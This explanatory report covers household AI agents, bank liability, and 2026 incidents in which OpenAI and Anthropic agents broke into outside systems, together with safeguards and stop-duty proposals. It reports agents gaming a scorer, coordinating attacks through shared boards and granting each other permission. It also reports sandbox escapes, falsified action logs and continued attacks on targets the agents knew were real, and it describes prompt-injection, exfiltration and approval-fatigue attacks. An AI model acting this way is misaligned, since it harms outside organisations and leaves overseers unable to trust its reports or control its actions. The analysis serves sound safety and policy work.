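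Warnings from people who work in security are even weaker evidence. Lynette Owens of TrendLife, which advises households about AI, told CBS News that prompt injection incidents were increasing, but the article gives no figures and describes no victims. She would let an agent compare prices but not use her credit card. Matt Fredrikson, who founded the AI security company Gray Swan AI, gives his agents a fair amount of autonomy, but he monitors them with tools his company builds, which most families do not have.

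CNA reports that Singapore's government advised people in November to keep agents away from banking, government and healthcare accounts, and never to give them passwords. This advice is safer than what the agents' makers offer, but it rules out some of the jobs people might most want help with.

### Who pays for a mistake

If an agent spends too much, its user may have to bear the loss. Douglas Wood, a media and technology lawyer, told CBS News that giving an agent a card makes the agent an authorised user. The card issuer can then argue that the customer authorised the purchase, even if the agent ignored its instructions. This is one lawyer's reading, not a court ruling, but at least one large American bank has written something similar into its terms.

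*Banks Are Getting Scared of AI Agents, Including Their Own* (Gil, 2026) describes a Wells Fargo customer agreement due to take effect on 24 November. The agreement warns customers that they use any AI agent at their own risk. The bank will treat a payment by an agent as authorised even if the agent went beyond what the customer intended, unless the law provides otherwise. JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab and Bank of America had already issued similar warnings or restrictions. Asked about Muse, Citigroup's chief executive, Jane Fraser, said that banks would not abandon the controls that protect their customers.

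Wells Fargo's rule shifts the loss from the bank to the customer when an agent sends money to the wrong account, but it doesn't make the agent less likely to do so. Customers may become more careful about what they connect, but the bank has less reason to catch the error. The agents' makers cover only some of these losses. Eligible purchases that Muse makes through Stripe's Link service come with free returns and cover for lost or damaged goods, but this protection doesn't extend to mistaken bank transfers.

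On 23 November Reuters reported that several large and midsize American banks were tightening controls on the agents they run themselves, after OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The report, which Gil summarises, relied on people familiar with the matter and did not attribute the tighter controls to a failure at any of these banks.

Some banks now limit how long an agent can run and which data and critical systems it can reach. One source said banks were starting to treat agents more like employees, giving them their own credentials and permissions. Banks are also looking for ways to detect an agent that uses an employee's login, and are reviewing "kill switches" to disconnect a malfunctioning agent.

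These measures reduce the damage an agent can do, rather than settling who pays for it afterwards. A bank can afford a team to set and enforce them, but a family has to make many of the same decisions through a series of permission screens. Robb, who reviews technology for a living, misunderstood one of those screens.

### Whom the agent works for

Muse is free for most uses and has no advertising. Zuckerberg has said Meta plans to pay for it by taking a cut of transactions. Meta says it does not share people's conversations with its advertising systems, which addresses a concern about privacy but not the concern about commissions.

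Suppose a family asks an agent whether to replace a ten-year-old washing machine. If the agent's maker receives 3% of each sale, it earns £18 on a £600 machine, £12 on a £400 machine, and at most 45p if the agent suggests fitting a new £15 door seal instead. The agent may still recommend the seal, and its maker has some reason to want that, because people who feel cheated will leave. But the family cannot easily tell whether the commission affected the advice. A monthly subscription, which is how OpenAI charges for dots, gives the maker less reason to favour the expensive machine.

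Shops are building assistants too, and their interests are easier to see. Lindsay Owens, a consumer protection expert, told CBS News that people who used Sparky, Walmart's shopping assistant, had baskets almost 40% larger than those of people who browsed normally. She suggested that some agents might be steering users toward spending more.

They might be, but this figure alone cannot show it, because people choose whether to use Sparky. For example, customers might make two kinds of purchase, a weekly shop for $100 and a top-up for $20, and use the assistant mostly for the weekly shop.

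| | Weekly shops | Top-ups | Average basket |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the assistant | 80% | 20% | $84 |
| Without it | 50% | 50% | $60 |

In this example, the average basket is 40% larger with the assistant, although nobody bought anything extra. Larger baskets may have other innocent explanations, such as customers combining two orders into one or finding things they wanted but could not locate before.

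A fairer test would be to offer the assistant to a random half of customers and compare what the two groups spent over several months. Higher spending by the group with the assistant would not prove manipulation, since people may be happy with what they bought. Stronger evidence would be that the assistant hid cheaper products that met the customer's request, or that its users returned more of their purchases.

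### Downloads and use

Muse topped Apple's App Store and had "millions of downloads" within weeks, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. That is the best available figure for the size of this market, but it doesn't measure how many people still use Muse a month later or how many let it do more than read.

Access is also narrower than the publicity suggests. Muse launched only in the United States, although Meta says it built the agent for billions of people. Individuals could get Dots through a subscription starting at $100 a month, but not in Britain, Switzerland or the European Economic Area. When Altman announced them, he said OpenAI would offer a mass-market product "someday". In January 2025 he had suggested that agents might join the workforce that year.

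Even where people have agents, other companies can limit what the agents do. The restaurant-booking service Resy says it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, and businesses can refuse Google's automated calls. On the grocery service Instacart, Google's agent fills the basket, but the user has to complete the order.

Caution among users has a similar effect. Franco lets agents read his inbox but would not give them his credit card without strict limits, and several experts who spoke to CBS News would not give them a card at all. People may grant more access as they get used to the agents, and Google's free version had been available for only a few weeks by the start of December. For now, many people who have tried a personal agent seem to want it to find and prepare things but leave the spending to them.

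## Summer and autumn 2026: agents enter outside systems, and developers pause

Between April and July 2026, AI agents broke into the computer systems of several organisations in Australia and elsewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing these agents, mostly without the safeguards that protect customers. The agents acted entirely through network connections, and none of them controlled a lock or a boiler.

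| Case | Agents | What they reached | Time until the developer noticed | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare statistics portal, June | 1 | Program files, settings and data | Up to 54 days | Agent took non-public statistics |
| Hugging Face, July | About 700 | Dozens of servers | 8 days | Agents took private data and published some of it |
| Three organisations, from April | 6 test runs | A database, an application and a security firm's systems | About three months for the earliest | Agents took logins and company data |

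### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament, reports that the agent broke into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data.

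OpenAI later told Services Australia, the government agency responsible for Medicare, that the agent had also created a small test file on the server. The company said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records, deleted anything or kept a way back in. The known harm is small, but the task was an ordinary research question, not a hacking test, and should have needed only reading.

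OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, but OpenAI did not tell Services Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It emailed an inbox meant for tips from the public, and staff found the message the next day. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone. He agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the email. He also called it "not super-sophisticated", which is not reassuring, because the agency had missed it for twelve weeks. In all, OpenAI's agents had accessed data in at least five Australian government websites.

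### Hugging Face

The July case began with ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag, as proof. On 8 July OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. Each worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that should have cut it off from the internet and the other agents.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reconstructs what happened next. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. An agent given one of these asked for help by leaving a message in a software store that all the sandboxes shared. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were posting there, and by the end of 13 July about 1,200 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

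The agents quickly worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had found each flag, so they looked for ways to fool it. On 11 July some of them attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and about 700 eventually joined in.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained logins to the company's messaging platform. By 19 July they also had full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. This gained them nothing in the test, because OpenAI's scorer did not check how they got the flags and would have accepted the ones they already had.

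This case combines misalignment with a mistake. The agents pursued a passing score in a way OpenAI did not want, and they were wrong about what passing required.

### What the numbers add

The 700 agents that joined the attack were 58% of the 1,200 that used the message board. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than 6% of all the agents ever posted there. Some that found the board refused to take part, and one described the attack in its reasoning as "clearly unethical". Most of the others may never have seen the board, so they had nothing to refuse. Neither percentage gives the probability that a single agent would attack somebody.

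The evidence about how behaviour spread is clearer. One agent became an organiser and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with it. Most of the activity came from a single unreleased model. In his own summary of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) attributes roughly 5% to a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents that share a model are prone to correlated failure, and these agents could also pass their errors to one another.

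The agents even gave each other permission. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation. Approval from another copy of the same model adds very little protection, whereas a parent's confirmation protects a family because the parent knows what the family wants.

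The agents also worked faster than a person could read. Seventy thousand messages in about five days is 14,000 a day, and someone who spent ten seconds on each, eight hours a day, would get through about 2,900. OpenAI's staff were not reading the messages at all, so the volume does not explain why the company missed the attack. Its automatic monitoring of models' reasoning was not running on these tests either. OpenAI says the system it now uses would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

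One OpenAI team had already noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. In early July the agents overloaded the software store until it stopped working, and the security team rebuilt it. The leaders of that response did not know what the agents had been using the store for, and on 8 July the agents set up a new message board.

OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced an intrusion. OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

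Wijk and colleagues had unusual access, including about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models. But OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They spent six days at its offices and had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the reading. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. All the falsifications they saw were small, and Greenblatt calls them easy to notice, but they are still a concern for a developer that relies on such records to supervise its agents.

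### Six test runs out of 141,006

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports a review of 141,006 runs. In six of them, or about one in 23,500, Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. If such cases were spread evenly, a developer that reviewed 1,000 runs would have a 96% chance of finding none.

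Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment. The three models that took part responded differently to signs that their targets were real.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It took logins and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, it eventually recognised that the system was real but continued the attack.

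Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, whose logins Claude then stole and used. Early in the run, Claude noted in its reasoning that on the real internet this would be "NOT okay". It then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation, partly because the computer's clock showed the year 2026.

An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

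Anthropic considers these cases closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. That is a fair description of the open connection, but it is harder to accept for Opus 4.7, which had worked out that it was attacking a real target. Anthropic finds it encouraging that only the newest model stopped, but cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. Reuters reported on 9 September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

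The two organisations that Anthropic contacted first had not noticed the intrusion. Like Services Australia, they learned of it from the company whose model had carried it out.

### Wikis, late notices and a growing list

Outsiders found some cases that OpenAI had not announced. Fortune (2026) reported on 7 September that OpenAI's agents had used a German wiki as a message board. When the moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others on a backup page. On 9 September, Fortune (2026) described similar activity elsewhere, including close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki that a high-school teacher had built. The harm in these cases was mostly a nuisance to volunteers.

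OpenAI explained that it had handled the German case as a research matter, not a security one. "Historically, we have treated misalignment largely as a research question," it wrote in a post quoted by SiliconANGLE. That may have been reasonable when misaligned models only gave bad answers, but moderators were already cleaning up after these agents.

By 26 September OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). OpenAI says that in some cases models had only used internet access in unintended ways, so the figure is not a count of break-ins. NDTV's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* reports that Hugging Face was still the most severe case found. The count could rise, because OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of records.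 The review goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

### Whether customers' agents would do the same

The agents in the largest cases were hacking into software, which hardly anyone asks a household agent to do. They also lacked protections that customers' versions have. When OpenAI repeated ExploitGym tests after the July attack, using the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than 100-fold. This is the best evidence that the attack is a poor guide to how ordinary products behave, although it comes from OpenAI.

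A 100-fold reduction, applied crudely to the 700 attackers, would still leave as many as seven, and a single agent was enough to start the main message board. Personal agents such as Meta's Muse also run in large numbers on virtual machines in one company's cloud, so they depend on the same kind of isolation that failed at OpenAI.

The Medicare case is the strongest evidence here that the problem is not limited to security tests. Like the others, that agent lacked the usual safeguards, but its task was one that a journalist or a student might give an agent today. Nobody has published a test of how often the version customers use would go as far.

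Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that in her personal view the Hugging Face attack was a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". OpenAI had another, much milder warning shot within a month.

### Two pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI's first pause was partial. It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune (2026) reported on 18 August that smaller training runs and tests were continuing, while the largest planned runs remained on hold. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. At the end of August, it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had also paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

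On 20 September a configuration error gave an OpenAI research model limited internet access during training. This time OpenAI paused training, testing and other tool-using work on its most capable models. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

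The second pause lasted 11 days, during which OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from their sandboxes. The agents succeeded. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account of agents that moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked. OpenAI says the tests found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing, which does not rule out difficult routes or routes that the monitors would have to catch.

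The outside reviewers METR and Redwood Research said on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses at OpenAI, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

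### The argument over slowing down

On 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first of these unilaterally. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed and promised to match that commitment, while Elon Musk posted "Dario is right".

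Outside evaluators could have shortened some of the summer's delays. People at OpenAI, for example, saw signs in May that did not lead to action until July. But letting evaluators in does not by itself slow a company down. Companies would slow down if they coordinated their pace, but each would need its rivals to agree.

President Trump rejected restraint. By 14 September he had said that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, Axios reported. Two weeks later he vowed never to "stifle" the technology, according to the Associated Press.

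On 15 September, according to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. OpenAI's pauses and its shelved model partly support his view, since OpenAI chose to stop without any agreement with its rivals. However, both pauses came after agents had reached the internet, and OpenAI alone decided when it was safe to resume.

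## Limits on what agents may do, and whether they keep up

OpenAI resumed training in October after cutting its agents off from the internet. Families and companies can limit their own agents too. The main ways are to give an agent less access, ask a person to confirm its actions, allow time to undo them, cap what it can spend, and build limits into the appliances it controls.

In the expected-harm model, each limit lowers at least one of four terms: the number of actions (*n*), the chance that an action goes wrong (*p*), the loss from an uncorrected error (*L*) and the share of errors that nobody catches in time (*u*). Some limits remain more effective than others as an agent controls more devices and takes more actions.

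| Limit | In the heating example | Term it lowers | With more devices and actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The agent can set only 18 to 21 °C and cannot read email | *n*, *p* and *L* | Holds if somebody checks each new permission |
| Confirmation | A parent approves a new electricity contract | *u* | Weakens as requests multiply |
| Undo period | The contract waits a day before it goes out | *u* | Holds if somebody reads the notices |
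| Spending cap | The agent can spend £50 a month | *L* | Holds if one cap covers every account |
| Physical limit | The boiler shuts off when it overheats | *L* | Holds for each device, but not for the total across many homes |

### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its current task needs. The heating agent does not need email. Without email access, it cannot send a wrong message, so *n* for that action is zero. Strangers also cannot reach it by email, which lowers *p*. Restricting the agent to a narrow temperature range lowers *L*.

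In *The Integrator Advantage*, Koch and Wellbrock (2026) describe three ways to set up an agent in a small company, which also suit a home. A "read-first" agent compares tariffs but changes nothing. A "prepare-and-approve" agent fills in the contract and leaves a person to confirm it. A "standard-case" agent adjusts the heating within a narrow range by itself and asks about anything else. They also recommend giving an agent its own login, so that its owner can cancel that login separately and see which changes the agent made. Their paper contains no new data, but this advice follows ordinary security practice.

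The drawback of these limits is that an agent without access to email won't learn that the family's flight home is late, and will heat an empty house. Someone also has to set all the permissions, and people who have many to set tend to choose broad ones. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about 43% of active command-line users of Claude Code, a programming agent, had written rules that in practice let it run almost anything.

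Writing good rules in advance seems to be hard. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares people who wrote rules beforehand with people who approved an agent's actions one at a time. In an initial sample of 94 people, the rule writers blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the others. Only 16 people wrote rules, so the true gap could be from about 10 to 40 points.

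Even a well-chosen set of permissions can allow a bad result. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) is about steps that are acceptable separately but not together. For example, a family might let its agent read the calendar and write to the heating engineer. If the agent tells the engineer that the house will be empty for two weeks in August, it has stayed within both permissions but given someone outside the family information that could help a burglar.

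### Three abilities that are dangerous together

Some combinations of abilities are dangerous enough to avoid altogether. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three that together let a stranger steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate outwards. The stranger puts an instruction in the untrusted content, and the agent follows it by sending out the private data. If the agent lacks any one of these abilities, the theft fails. For example, the burglar's invitation that asks for the dates when the house is empty works only on an agent that has all three.

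The trifecta covers only theft, so it misses a stranger who wants to turn the heating off. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) therefore widens the third ability to include changing anything. Meta advises that, until prompt injection can be reliably detected, an agent should have no more than two of the three abilities in one session. If it needs all three, a person or another reliable check must approve what it does. The heating agent has all three, so the family would have to remove one or supervise it.

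| Ability removed | What changes | What the family loses |
|---|---|---|
| Reading untrusted text | The agent sees only calendar entries that the family wrote | It misses a parents' evening that the school adds |
| Private data and sensitive systems | The agent has neither the calendar nor the heating controls | It can give only general advice |
| Acting or communicating outwards | The agent proposes a schedule | Somebody has to change the settings every day |

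The rule depends on what counts as sensitive. Willison objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of reading untrusted text and changing things as "safe". An agent might have no access to the calendar but read energy-saving tips on a public forum and control the boiler. If nobody classes the boiler as a sensitive system, the agent complies with the rule, and a planted tip could still leave the grandmother cold. Any household device that can hurt somebody should count as sensitive. Meta also warns that its rule does not protect against an agent's ordinary mistakes.

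Willison thinks blocking an agent's outward communication usually reduces its usefulness the least. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, does this by limiting network requests. Even with the mode on, a planted instruction can still reach the model and distort its answer. OpenAI's head of security said the mode was for people at higher risk, who would accept some loss of function.

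Closing every channel through which an agent can send out data is difficult. Willison (2026) describes an attack on Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that could contact only approved websites. One of these sites belonged to Anthropic, so researchers had the agent upload files there to an attacker's account. In July, another researcher got Claude to reveal a user's name by following links one letter at a time. Anthropic has since closed that gap.

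Adding a tool can complete the dangerous combination without anyone intending it. Willison worries about MCP because it encourages people to mix tools from different makers, none of whom can see the whole set. He also distrusts filters that claim to catch 95% of attacks. If a burglar sends 50 different invitations and the filter has a separate 5% chance of missing each one, there is a 92% chance that at least one gets through. If the agent cannot send messages, it will not email the dates, no matter how many invitations arrive.

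### The time it takes to approve everything

Asking a person to confirm each action lowers *u* if the person reads the requests. If the heating agent takes 200 actions a day and a parent spends 10 seconds checking each one, checking takes about 33 minutes a day, or about 203 hours a year. An agent that cuts the heating bill by £150 a year would then save the family about 74p per hour of checking. If the number of devices and the number of actions both doubled, checking would take about 67 minutes a day.

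Programmers who have to approve an agent's actions don't keep checking them carefully. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests. Most requests are harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic had an outside firm pay 1,053 testers to work on a coding task, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

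The testers weren't working on their own projects and knew somebody was evaluating them, so they may have expected no real damage. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it used to justify asking people for approval less often. In the experiment on permission rules, people who approved actions one at a time did better, but they still let through 40.3% of the overreaching actions they saw, which is too many for a main safeguard.

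Part of the problem is that some requests don't show users what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the request did not show what the command would do to their files. Some reports had both problems. A thermostat request would have the same flaw if it showed "mode 2" instead of "heating off until 5 pm". *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that requests should also show whether the user can reverse the action.

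An attacker could exploit tired reviewers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind researchers expect attacks designed to cause approval fatigue. A planted instruction might have the agent ask for approval of forty harmless changes to the lights before it asks to unlock the door.

### Asking less often

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited budget, better spent on five requests than on three hundred. One way to choose the five is to have the agent ask only about actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents, and Claude judged only 0.8% of them irreversible. At that rate, the heating agent would ask for approval of an average of 1.6 of its 200 daily actions, which would take the reviewer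 16 seconds a day.

The share of actions that can be undone may be different in a house, and whether a particular action can be undone can depend on the day. If the heating is turned down in October, the parents can easily turn it back up, but after a freezing night they cannot undo the effect of the cold on the grandmother.

The same study found that as Claude Code users gained experience, they shifted from approving each action to watching the agent and interrupting when needed. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of the agent's turns to about 9%. Anthropic concludes that laws should not require people to approve every action, because this would slow work down without necessarily making it safer.

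The approval figures support that conclusion, but the interruptions are weaker evidence that people are still supervising. People most often interrupted to give Claude missing information or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Programmers also sit at the screen and can test the code, whereas a heating agent works while the family is asleep.

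Software can also do the checking. In August 2026 Anthropic began to make "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for many customers. In this mode, a second model reviews each action and blocks those that look dangerous. It blocked 89.0% of the commands in the test with paid testers, and did as well late in a session as early. The testers caught six commands that it missed, so using both would have raised the total only to 89.6%.

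As the number of actions grows, an automatic check keeps up far better than a person does. But its failures are correlated, since one model checking commands in a million homes will tend to miss the same dangerous command in all of them.

Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test of three Claude models in auto mode. Each model faced 72 attacks, repeated ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. Counting only the 72 distinct attacks, the true success rate is probably below about 4%. If all 720 attempts were independent, that limit would be 0.4%. Neither figure covers new kinds of attack. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for permission, but wants more independent tests.

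### Limits that work while nobody is watching

An undo period delays an action or lets somebody reverse it, which lowers *u*. The heating agent could hold a new electricity contract for a day and tell both parents. People in the EU and Britain already have a legal right to cancel most online purchases within 14 days, and in Britain this includes new energy contracts. That right does not cover flights or fresh food, and no undo period helps with an unlocked door. People will also stop reading an agent's notices if it sends 30 a day.

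A spending cap lowers *L* and needs no attention once it is in place. Willison recommends strict spending limits on any account whose login a programming agent can see. The cap has to apply to total spending. A family that allows £100 a month on each of eight services has allowed £800 a month, and an agent limited to £50 per purchase can still spend £1,000 by making twenty purchases. A low cap blocks some useful purchases, such as a £600 washing machine. If agents in a million homes share a fault, a cap of £50 per home still allows £50 million of losses.

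Physical limits are the hardest for an agent to get around, because the appliance itself enforces them. Most boilers have a cut-out that stops the burner when the water gets too hot. Many heating systems also turn on automatically when the temperature falls to about 5 °C, which keeps the pipes from freezing but is still too cold for a frail person. A restrictor that stops a window from opening more than 10 centimetres keeps most burglars out, but it also lets in less fresh air and may block a way out in a fire.

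Some built-in limits help more as the number of devices grows. Since 2022, British rules have required new home car chargers to wait a random time, by default up to ten minutes, before they start charging or change their charging rate. If the 205,000 water heaters in the grid example did the same, their demand would climb to 1,027 megawatts at about 100 megawatts a minute instead of all at once, and nobody would notice the delay in their hot water.

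### Who is liable

No special law in the EU or the United States settles who is liable for an agent's actions when these limits fail, so courts have to apply older rules. These rules tend to hold users to the purchases their agents make. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed it. The Act lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with a seller's program, but not mistakes made by their own program.

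US federal law limits how much customers can lose to unauthorised card payments and bank transfers. For bank transfers, the protection generally doesn't cover transfers made by someone to whom the customer gave the card or login. It is unclear whether this exclusion extends to software, which leaves room for terms like Wells Fargo's.

A business that runs an agent is in a similar position. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about a fare. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision does not bind other courts, but few of them seem likely to accept that argument.

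If an AI agent causes physical damage, its maker may have to pay. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If a defective agent that controls a home's heating lets the pipes burst, the family can claim from the agent's maker without proving negligence, though they must generally show that the defect caused the damage. They cannot use the directive to recover money that the agent spent on an unwanted contract, because that loss is purely financial. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability.

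### What EU and US rules require

The EU AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and bring it to a safe state. Businesses that use such a system must suspend it if they have reason to think it poses certain risks. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) points out that the Act does not specify who may order a suspension, on what evidence, or when the system may restart.

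These duties are also not yet in force. The EU has postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). Even then, a household heating agent would probably not count as high-risk, because the Act's list includes safety components in the supply of heating and electricity but not an assistant in one family's home. It is less clear whether the list covers the more important case of a company that can switch 200,000 boilers at once.

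Rules for connected devices cover more homes but address a different problem. Britain has banned easily guessed default passwords on these devices since 2024. Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. From December 2027, manufacturers must also make products secure by default and provide updates. These rules make it harder to break into a thermostat, but they don't help when an assistant obeys instructions planted in an invitation, because the thermostat receives a valid command from the family's own account.

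According to Perez, US state AI laws require companies to report, assess or disclose, but do not give anyone the power to halt a running system. Even if an audit found that an agent often left old people in the cold, no official could use these laws to switch it off. Some of the laws also have high thresholds. California's law on advanced models, in force since January 2026, mainly covers catastrophes that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

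One reason for these gaps may be that the major regulations predate agents as a product, a point Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) make in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*. They work for an auditing company, which would gain from wider rules, but the dates of the regulations support their claim.

### A duty to make agents stoppable

Perez proposes to fill the gap with a legal duty to keep agents stoppable. The duty would apply at every point where somebody can stop an agent, because stopping it in one place may leave its work running in another. If the maker of the heating agent shuts down the model, for example, the boiler may still follow the schedule it received yesterday.

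Governments would gain emergency powers to order agents stopped at the computing infrastructure level, and regulators and independent evaluators would get the evidence they need. A second layer of rules would cover stops that fail, with backup channels and plans to contain and repair the damage.

Perez supports this with a review of about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, what was missing was mostly the technical means in cases involving physical harm or agents, and mostly legal authority in cases involving harms such as fraud and deepfakes. He also surveyed 40 laws and other AI governance documents and found that only seven had binding requirements on stopping AI systems.

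The 80% figure shows less than it seems to, because two language models classified the incidents and a database of reported harms will contain few cases in which somebody stopped a system before it did damage. Perez also found that stops were more common for more autonomous systems. He takes this as an early sign of the problem with agents, but it could equally mean that people already watch these systems more closely.

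A government's power to stop AI models can itself do harm. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access did not return until 1 July. The government published no specific security finding, and Anthropic disputed the need for the order. Perez uses the case to argue for clear rules on who decides and on what evidence. A critic could reply that a new emergency power would lead to more such orders even with clear rules.

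Stopping abruptly can also be dangerous. An agent that halts on a January night after turning the boiler off leaves the family without heating. Stopping the agents in a million homes at once from a central control could cause the failure it was meant to prevent, and an attacker who gained access to that control could cause the failure on purpose. Spreading the power to stop agents across several companies makes each company less critical, but gives attackers more targets.

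A narrower duty would avoid much of this. A company whose assistant controls heating in many homes could have to prove that every thermostat returns to a safe preset temperature if the assistant stops sending commands. It could test this on a mild day by disconnecting the assistant from a few hundred volunteers' homes. The fallback would protect the other homes whether the assistant stopped because of a government order, an attack or a power cut at a data centre.
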